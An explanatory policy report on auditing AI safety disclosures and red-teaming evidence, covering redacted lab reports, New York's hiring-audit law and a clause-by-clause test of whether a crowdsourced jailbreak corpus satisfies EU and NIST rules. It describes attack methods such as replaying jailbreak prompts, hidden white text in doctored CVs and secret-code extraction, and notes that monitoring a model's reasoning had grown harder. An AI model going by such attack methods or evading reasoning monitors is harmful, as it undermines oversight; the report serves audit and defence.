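According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version of the August report said that AI had made Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the confidential version, the company gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, and added that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators. The public version would have left readers more certain than the company was. An auditor with access to both versions should compare the wording of the main conclusions as well as the figures, because uncertainty is easily lost when somebody shortens a document.

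OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra discloses choices better than it justifies them, at least in the parts that Martino Lena discusses. OpenAI disclosed that it counted refusals as successes, which readers can allow for when interpreting the scores. It also disclosed that monitoring the model's reasoning had become harder and less reliable. It released the model anyway, treated the model's underlying alignment as the main safeguard, and committed to not accepting any further loss in its ability to monitor that reasoning.

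The Code treats this kind of change as relevant to a Model Report. Measure 7.5 lists a chain of thought that is less legible to humans as an example of information the AI Office should receive. OpenAI's undertaking also resembles the conditions in Measure 7.2 under which a justification would no longer hold. To make the undertaking auditable, OpenAI would have to specify how it measures monitorability and how large a drop would count.

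### What the public can and cannot check

Anyone can check that a system card exists, that its figures add up and that it identifies a model and a date. People with an ordinary account can try published attacks on the product, though the provider may have changed it since the tests. They can also compare outside reviews with what the provider wrote.

Outside readers can't see the random samples, the logs or the version with few safeguards. They also can't tell whether a test missing from the card was never run or was run but not published. Anthropic says it can't share everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. The first reason clearly justifies withholding a working jailbreak. The second is harder for outsiders to assess, since the company decides what is sensitive and readers never see what it removed.

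An outside evaluator can close part of this gap, as METR did at Anthropic with its table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. But METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so public access to it would not have settled every question. This kind of reporting has no agreed rules yet, as Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges, so two evaluators with the same access may disclose quite different amounts.

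### How New York's audit law turned into paperwork

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year and to publish a summary. The main statistic is the impact ratio. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. US regulators traditionally start to suspect discrimination when the ratio falls below 0.8.

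For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and the notices that the law requires for job applicants. They found 18 reports and 13 notices. Some of those employers weren't hiring in the city at the time. Consumer Reports' *New Research* gives a count of 14 reports and 12 notices among 267 employers with open jobs there.

The low numbers don't prove that the other employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide whether theirs does. Two companies with the same software can reach different conclusions because one gives the software's score more weight. An employer without a report may have no tool that the law covers, or may have commissioned an audit, disliked the result and kept it private. The study calls this situation, in which outsiders can't tell whether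 anyone has failed to comply, "null compliance".

The law also requires no particular result. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though publishing it might help somebody sue under other discrimination laws. Employers who don't comply and publish nothing avoid that risk. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules leave much of the method to the auditor, including how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The rules also don't specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring decision.

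The published audits were often poor. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting 116 of them, from 44 reports, for *Auditing the Audits*. Some used test data instead of data on real applicants, which the law allows when there isn't enough real data. In one case the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so the result didn't measure the tool. In other reports, selection rates didn't match the counts in the same table. In 83% of the audits, race or sex was missing for some applicants, and in several it was missing for far more applicants than it was recorded for.

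Employers and auditors also replaced old reports with new ones at the same web address, so only people who had saved a copy could compare them. Without version numbers, Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell whether a changed result reflected a changed tool. Some employers' reports contained identical figures, possibly because the law lets several employers pool their data. One auditor issued verdicts of "passed", even when most applicants' demographic data was missing, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had issued a failing verdict. Employers may have withheld failed audits, but readers couldn't tell from the published ones.

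A regulator could have caught much of this by reading the audits closely. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city department responsible for the law and in December 2025 called its enforcement "ineffective". According to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department didn't use its formal workbook for such reviews or consult the city's technology office. It relied on complaints to find violations, yet 75% of the test calls the Comptroller's staff made to the city hotline never reached the department. It has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

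Bias audits differ from red teaming, and some of New York's problems are less likely to recur under the AI Act. The AI Office deals with a small number of providers, which must notify the Commission when a model crosses the compute threshold, and signatories send their reports directly to the Office. But the Office also has to judge results without an official pass mark, and the provider largely chooses the test methods. Feffer and colleagues found similarly thin reporting of fixes in red teaming, and warned that offering red teaming as an answer to every risk comes close to security theatre.

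### Warning signs in the contest provider's file

Each of these failures leaves traces a reviewer can look for. The right-hand column shows how these traces might appear in the contest provider's file.

| What went wrong elsewhere | What to look for in this file |
|---|---|
| An auditor used random numbers as applicants' scores (Gerchick and colleagues) | Most of the 20,000 prompts ask for things like discount codes, which have no connection to a systemic risk |
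| Different employers' audits contained identical results | The figure of 12 in 20,000 also appears in the report for the provider's previous model |
| New reports overwrote old ones | There is no changelog, and nobody can find the earlier Model Report |
| Audits didn't identify the version of the tool | Under "model tested", the provider has entered only the brand name |
| Selection rates didn't match the counts beside them | The prompts in the separate harm categories add up to 19,400 |
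| A company counted a missing answer as a negative one (METR) | The provider counted timeouts and empty responses as refusals |
| An auditor never published a "fail" | The contest organizer sells a "robust" badge and can't name a model that missed it |
| A vendor claimed that its audit had ensured freedom from any bias | The summary calls the model "proven safe against attack" |
| Developers published little about their fixes (Feffer and colleagues) | The word "remediated" stands beside all 12 successes, without dates or retests |

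Most of these signs may have innocent explanations, so a reviewer who finds one should ask about it before drawing a conclusion. A missing version number may be an oversight that an engineer can correct from the log in ten minutes. Identical results for two models might mean that the provider copied the old page, or that the same number of prompts happened to succeed against the new model. The reviewer could tell which by checking the list of successful prompts.

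The provider's response to a question about a warning sign is often more informative than the sign itself. If it produces the log the same day and the numbers match, the file was merely untidy. If it instead offers a longer description of its testing process, the reviewer should ask for the log again and treat the claim as unsupported if it doesn't arrive. A sweeping summary is more serious than an untidy table because somebody chose the wording, and customers and investors may not read any further.

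Reviewers can fall into the same habits as the people they review. The New York department had a procedure, the documents and two years, but missed most of what the Comptroller's staff later found in the same audits. A regulator that finds only one problem in 32 files should have a second person review a few of them again without knowing what the first reviewer concluded.

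## Deciding clause by clause whether a crowdsourced corpus is enough

The European rules contain many separate requirements, and the 20,000 contest prompts help with some of them and are useless for others. Companies that sell crowdsourced testing are therefore partly right that the rules endorse it, as are critics who reply that a purchased collection of attacks proves very little.

### What the sellers claim

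In *The EU’s GPAI Code of Practice Highlights A Security-Centered Approach to AI*, Booth and Woolslayer, two of HackerOne's policy staff, argue that the Code makes red teaming, vulnerability disclosure and bug bounties essential for advanced AI. HackerOne runs bug bounties for other companies and sells red teaming of AI systems. It recommended these practices while experts were drafting the Code, and Booth and Woolslayer say many of its recommendations appear in the final text. They end by inviting readers to contact the company, so their post is partly an advertisement.

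The Code contains better arguments for a crowdsourced corpus than the ones its proponents use. Measure 3.2 lists red teaming as an evaluation method. Measure 3.5 requires signatories to consider a list of monitoring methods that includes bug bounties and community-driven evaluations, so a signatory that never considered a bounty would have skipped part of the measure. In the recitals, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces with the chapter, signatories recognise the advantages of sharing evaluation methods and the importance of involving outside experts and lay people. If ten companies share a corpus, each pays less and a regulator can compare their results.

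A seller could also cite the recital on innovation, under which a more efficient method deserves recognition as an advance in the state of the art if the provider can demonstrate equal or better safety outcomes. A large crowd competing for modest prizes might be such a method, but a replay with one try per prompt doesn't demonstrate those outcomes.

HackerOne mostly sells live testing, which is better than a set of stored prompts. According to HackerOne's *H1 AI Red Teaming*, vetted researchers and automated attackers test the customer's own system for 15 or 30 days, following a threat model written for it. The customer receives transcripts of the attacks that worked, suggested fixes and a retest. Ilana Arbisser, who works on AI safety at Snap, says on the same page that human ingenuity often outperforms adversarial datasets, which is a good argument for choosing live testing over buying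 a dataset.

Sellers' legal claims also need checking. Booth and Woolslayer list frequent red teaming, third-party vulnerability reporting and bug bounties as requirements of the Safety and Security chapter. All three appear together in Appendix 4.5, as measures to protect the model and the company's networks from intruders. Booth and Woolslayer also write that signatories "will be presumed to conform" with the Act, but only harmonised standards give that presumption. In *What You Should Know About The Next Wave of EU AI Act*, Booth gave August 2025 as the start of the high-risk requirements, a year before the date then in the Act. She expected the documentation duties for models with systemic risk to start in 2026, but they started in August 2025.

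The product page has a similar problem. It quotes Anthropic's safeguards team as saying that a challenge with over 300,000 interactions produced "zero universal jailbreaks". The challenge appears to be the February 2025 demo, for which Anthropic later reported one universal jailbreak.

Gautam is more careful in *Advancing AI Red Teaming*. He describes a HackerOne feature that automatically links each accepted finding to the NIST framework and other catalogues, and states that this linking is not certification and doesn't guarantee compliance. Because the feature covers only accepted findings, in the contest case it would link the 12 successes and none of the 19,988 failures.

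### What the critics claim

The critics' main objection is that a purchased corpus contains old attacks written for other models. Contestants targeted the models the organizer gave them and stopped improving their prompts when the contest closed. The buyer can replay those prompts, patch its model against the ones that work, and repeat until the attack success rate looks good, without anyone having to look for new ways to break the model.

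Feffer and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about whether red teaming is concrete enough to structure regulation around, or is "the stuff of vibes". A fixed corpus is concrete, but only because it doesn't let the attacker respond to the model.

In *GPAI Code of Practice*, ALLAI, an advocacy group that took part in consultations on the Code, objects to letting providers set their own risk tiers and acceptance criteria, and to the exceptions that let them skip outside evaluation. Buying a corpus can make this problem worse, because a provider that picks the attacks, the grader and the pass mark can hardly fail. But ALLAI welcomes the Code's recognition of lay people and civil society, so it is not against involving a crowd.

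Old attacks are still useful in testing, since attacks that have beaten a strong model often work on others. The critics have a much stronger case against treating it as reassuring when a model withstands a replay of those attacks.

### The verdicts

The table assumes that the provider's model has systemic risk, that no exemption applies, and that the filing contains only what the hypothetical case describes. For Article 15, it also assumes that the company with the hiring tool relies on the same replay.

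"Meets" means the replay is enough for that requirement, "contributes" means it is useful but not enough on its own, and "does not meet" means the company needs something else. The last column shows whether each verdict follows from the requirement's wording or is an interpretation that no authority has confirmed. NIST's actions are voluntary, so failing one means only that the provider can't claim to have taken it.

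| Clause | What it asks | What the replay supplies | What is missing | Verdict | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 55(1)(a), the act of testing | Adversarial testing of the model | 20,000 attacks on the provider's own model | Nothing for this element | Meets | Interpretation |
| Article 55(1)(a), the whole duty | Documented, state-of-the-art testing to identify and mitigate systemic risks | A repeatable procedure and 12 weaknesses | Relevant attacks, current methods, full documentation, fixes | Contributes | Interpretation |
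| Code, Measure 1.2 | Lighter tests between full assessments | A quick automated test | Trigger points set in advance | Meets, once these exist | Text |
| Code, Measure 3.2 | Open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour | Ideas from contestants | People exploring this model | Does not meet | Text |
| Code, Appendix 3.1 | Internal and external validity, reproducibility | A run that others can repeat | Repeated tries, a check for missed successes, a comparison with real misuse | Contributes | Interpretation |
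| Code, Appendix 3.2 | Elicitation that matches likely attackers and expected use | One try per prompt | Persistence, tuning and tools | Does not meet | Text |
| Code, Appendix 3.3 | Tests of safeguards, as deep as the safety case requires | Known attacks | Attacks designed for these safeguards | Contributes | Interpretation |
| Code, Appendix 3.4 | A team with technical and domain expertise | Prompts, but no team | Staff who can judge a dangerous answer | Does not meet | Text |
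| Code, Appendix 3.5 | Evaluation by independent outsiders | Prompts that outsiders wrote | An outsider who runs the test and draws the conclusions | Does not meet | Text |
| Code, Measure 3.5 | Monitoring after release | A check for returning weaknesses | News of current use and attacks; free access for outside evaluators | Contributes | Interpretation |
| Code, Appendix 4.5 | Red teaming and bounties for network security | Nothing | A separate security test | Does not meet | Text |
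| Article 15, hiring tool | A system that resists attempts to manipulate it | Results for the underlying model | Attacks on the tool itself | Does not meet | Interpretation |
| NIST MP-2.3-005, MS-4.2-001 | Regular adversarial testing | One round | A schedule | Contributes | Text |
| NIST MS-2.7-007 | Red teaming against a list of attack types | Some prompt-based attacks | Data poisoning, model extraction and others | Contributes | Text |
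| NIST MS-2.5-005, MS-2.8-002 | Verified origin of test data; a record of testers' instructions | A file of unknown history | The organizer's records | Does not meet | Text |
| NIST MS-2.7-006 | The rate at which the company acts on recommendations from security checks | Nothing | A record of fixes | Does not meet | Text |

Companies will dispute some of these verdicts. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in Articles 15 and 55.

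The provider's best argument is that the replay satisfies Article 55(1)(a) as a whole, because the clause sets no minimum amount of testing and the replay is adversarial, follows a fixed procedure and leaves a record. The provider could add that any remaining systemic risks belong under Article 55(1)(b). A reviewer can answer that Article 55(1)(a) also covers mitigation, and that the provider has fixed nothing. The provider's narrow reading is even harder to defend if it has signed the Code, because the Code's recitals require signatories to interpret every measure in light of its objective, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risks.

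The verdict on safeguards, "contributes", could change in either direction. Replaying the corpus may be enough for a model that knows too little to be dangerous, but the verdict is generous if the whole case for release depends on a filter.

The sellers are largely right about monitoring. A live bounty on the released model would produce new attacks from current users, which a replay can't do. But it would not replace the free access that Measure 3.5 normally guarantees to independent evaluators.

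According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the article requires measures, where appropriate, to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks. The replay tests only prevention. Nobody recorded whether the monitoring staff noticed 20,000 attacks arriving from one account, or how they would have responded.

### Improving the filing one step at a time

The easiest improvement is to add provenance by getting the contest organizer's records. Suppose they show that 1,500 of the 20,000 prompts concern systemic risks such as chemical weapons and cyber offence, and that 200 of those had already succeeded against a strong model. The provider can now verify where its test data came from and attach the instructions that contestants received, so the ratings for MS-2.5-005 and MS-2.8-002 change to "meets".

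The verdicts under the Act and the Code stay the same. The filing looks weaker because it now cites 200 serious attacks instead of the larger figure of 20,000, but readers can tell what the failures mean. The provider should also check whether any contestants have withdrawn their prompts, because NIST suggests in MS-2.2-003 that people should be able to revoke consent to future use of their data.

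The provider next sends the prompts to the product customers use, with its filters, tools and system prompt switched on. The chapter applies to models, not systems, but its recitals call for the assessment to include the surrounding software as far as the provider can reasonably foresee it. Appendix 3.2 requires testing to match the expected use, so this test raises the verdict for that appendix from "does not meet" to "contributes". The provider still has to test the bare model, because a good filter can hide the model's weaknesses and other companies may build on the model without that filter.

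The hiring company has to do the same with its own tool. If it tests the tool with doctored CVs, Article 15 moves to "contributes". The company should not warn its monitoring staff beforehand, so that the test also shows whether they notice the attacks and how long they take to respond.

**Adding domain experts and adaptive testing** changes the most verdicts. Chemists and security specialists start from the 1,500 relevant prompts, write new ones, revise them after each refusal and repeat those that nearly worked. They also test the version with the fewest safeguards and read a random sample of the responses that the grader did not flag. If they do this well, Measure 3.2 and Appendices 3.2 and 3.4 move to "meets". So do Appendices 3.1 and 3.3, although these remain matters of interpretation because the Code doesn't specify how much testing is enough.

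A provider could hire a crowdsourcing company such as HackerOne for part of this work. If HackerOne counts in calendar days, its 30-day engagement includes about 21 working days, close to the 20 business days the Code gives as an example. The 15-day version has about half as many. HackerOne describes its researchers as skilled in prompt hacking, adversarial machine learning and AI safety. Those skills suit jailbreak testing, but the provider would have to ask separately for someone who can judge a synthesis route.

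**Bringing in a qualified outside evaluator** moves Appendix 3.5 to "meets", but only for the risks on which the evaluator is both qualified and independent. The AI Office has not settled its criteria, so whether a commercial testing company counts as independent is still open to interpretation.

Customers of commercial testing services usually expect full transcripts, but Appendix 3.5 of the Code bars a signatory from storing or analysing an outside evaluator's test inputs and outputs without express permission. The contract should therefore let the provider use successful attacks to make repairs but forbid training on the rest, so that the evaluator still has fresh attacks for the next test.

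Once the provider has fixed the weaknesses and retested to confirm the fixes, Article 55(1)(a) as a whole moves to "meets". This is the most important verdict, but it is still an interpretation and depends on complete documentation. If nine of the 12 attacks that originally succeeded have fixes, the provider can report a 75% fix rate under MS-2.7-006 and explain the other three. A schedule for future rounds would satisfy MP-2.3-005 and MS-4.2-001. For the hiring tool, Article 15 could arguably move to "meets" too, if the company has also dealt with the other attacks the article lists.

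*Europe's New AI Security Standard* (Woolslayer, 2026) describes EN 304 223, a useful model for such a schedule. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute published the standard in late 2025. It requires security testing before release, encourages independent testing and treats major updates as new releases. Compliance is not in itself a legal duty, but Woolslayer expects the standard to influence audits and purchasing. He works for HackerOne, which sells such tests.

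Three clauses would still not be fully met. Monitoring can't be complete before the model is on the market, Appendix 4.5 requires a separate team of security testers, and MS-2.7-007 requires tests for data poisoning and model extraction. The provider could have met almost all the other clauses without buying the contest prompts. The corpus gave the provider's experts a starting point and will help catch old weaknesses that return, which may well be worth the price, but the later steps supplied most of the evidence.

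### When a shared corpus is enough for a small organisation

Few small companies will face Article 55. The experts who led the drafting of the chapter assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's page. A small signatory may put less detail in its Model Report and ask the AI Office for help finding outside evaluators and monitoring its model. The recitals also allow simplified compliance where proportionate. But the Code's rules on rigour, elicitation and safeguards contain no exception for small companies, so a start-up with a frontier model should expect to test it about as thoroughly as a large company.

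Most small organisations build on somebody else's model. They can reasonably use a shared corpus as their main test if the worst likely outcome would cost little and be reversible, and if the developer has already tested the model for dangerous uses. The bakery qualifies, since a leaked discount code costs it some money and takes a minute to replace.

The bakery should still run the corpus on its own chatbot, because the vendor's results may come from a different configuration. It also needs its own attacks, since no contestant was trying to extract the word CRUMPET. An employee could write 30, including the breakfast poem, and send each ten times. At one minute per response, reading all 300 takes five hours, so the bakery doesn't need an automatic grader for these. It should repeat the test when the vendor changes the model. There is little evidence about what comparable businesses do, as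 the survey Gautam cites covered only organisations with revenue of at least $250 million.

A small company with a hiring tool has to do more, because Article 15 will apply to it whatever its size. It could pool doctored CVs with similar companies and share the cost of a specialist to check them, similar to the teams NIST suggests, which combine experts and the public. Each company would still have to run the CVs through its own tool, since one tool may strip out hidden white text that another passes on to the model. It would also need to add CVs for the languages and job types it serves, set its limits before testing, and pay an outsider to attack the finished tool for a few days.

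If the company has fine-tuned the underlying model, it can't rely on the developer's earlier results. NIST suggests re-evaluating such models (MP-4.1-007) and checking that fine-tuning has not weakened the safeguards (MS-2.7-008). NIST also warns against relying too heavily on third-party data and suggests identifying a fallback (GV-6.2-001). Companies that share a corpus therefore need to decide who will write new attacks if the organizer stops updating it.

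A shared corpus is not proportionate when a small company makes something dangerous. Suppose four people with a small budget fine-tune an open model to plan virology experiments. The product could cause serious harm, and the Code's recitals tie the degree of scrutiny to the risk. If they can't afford a virologist and a skilled red teamer, they can restrict the product to laboratories they have vetted or remove the functions they can't test, and if neither is possible, they should not release it.
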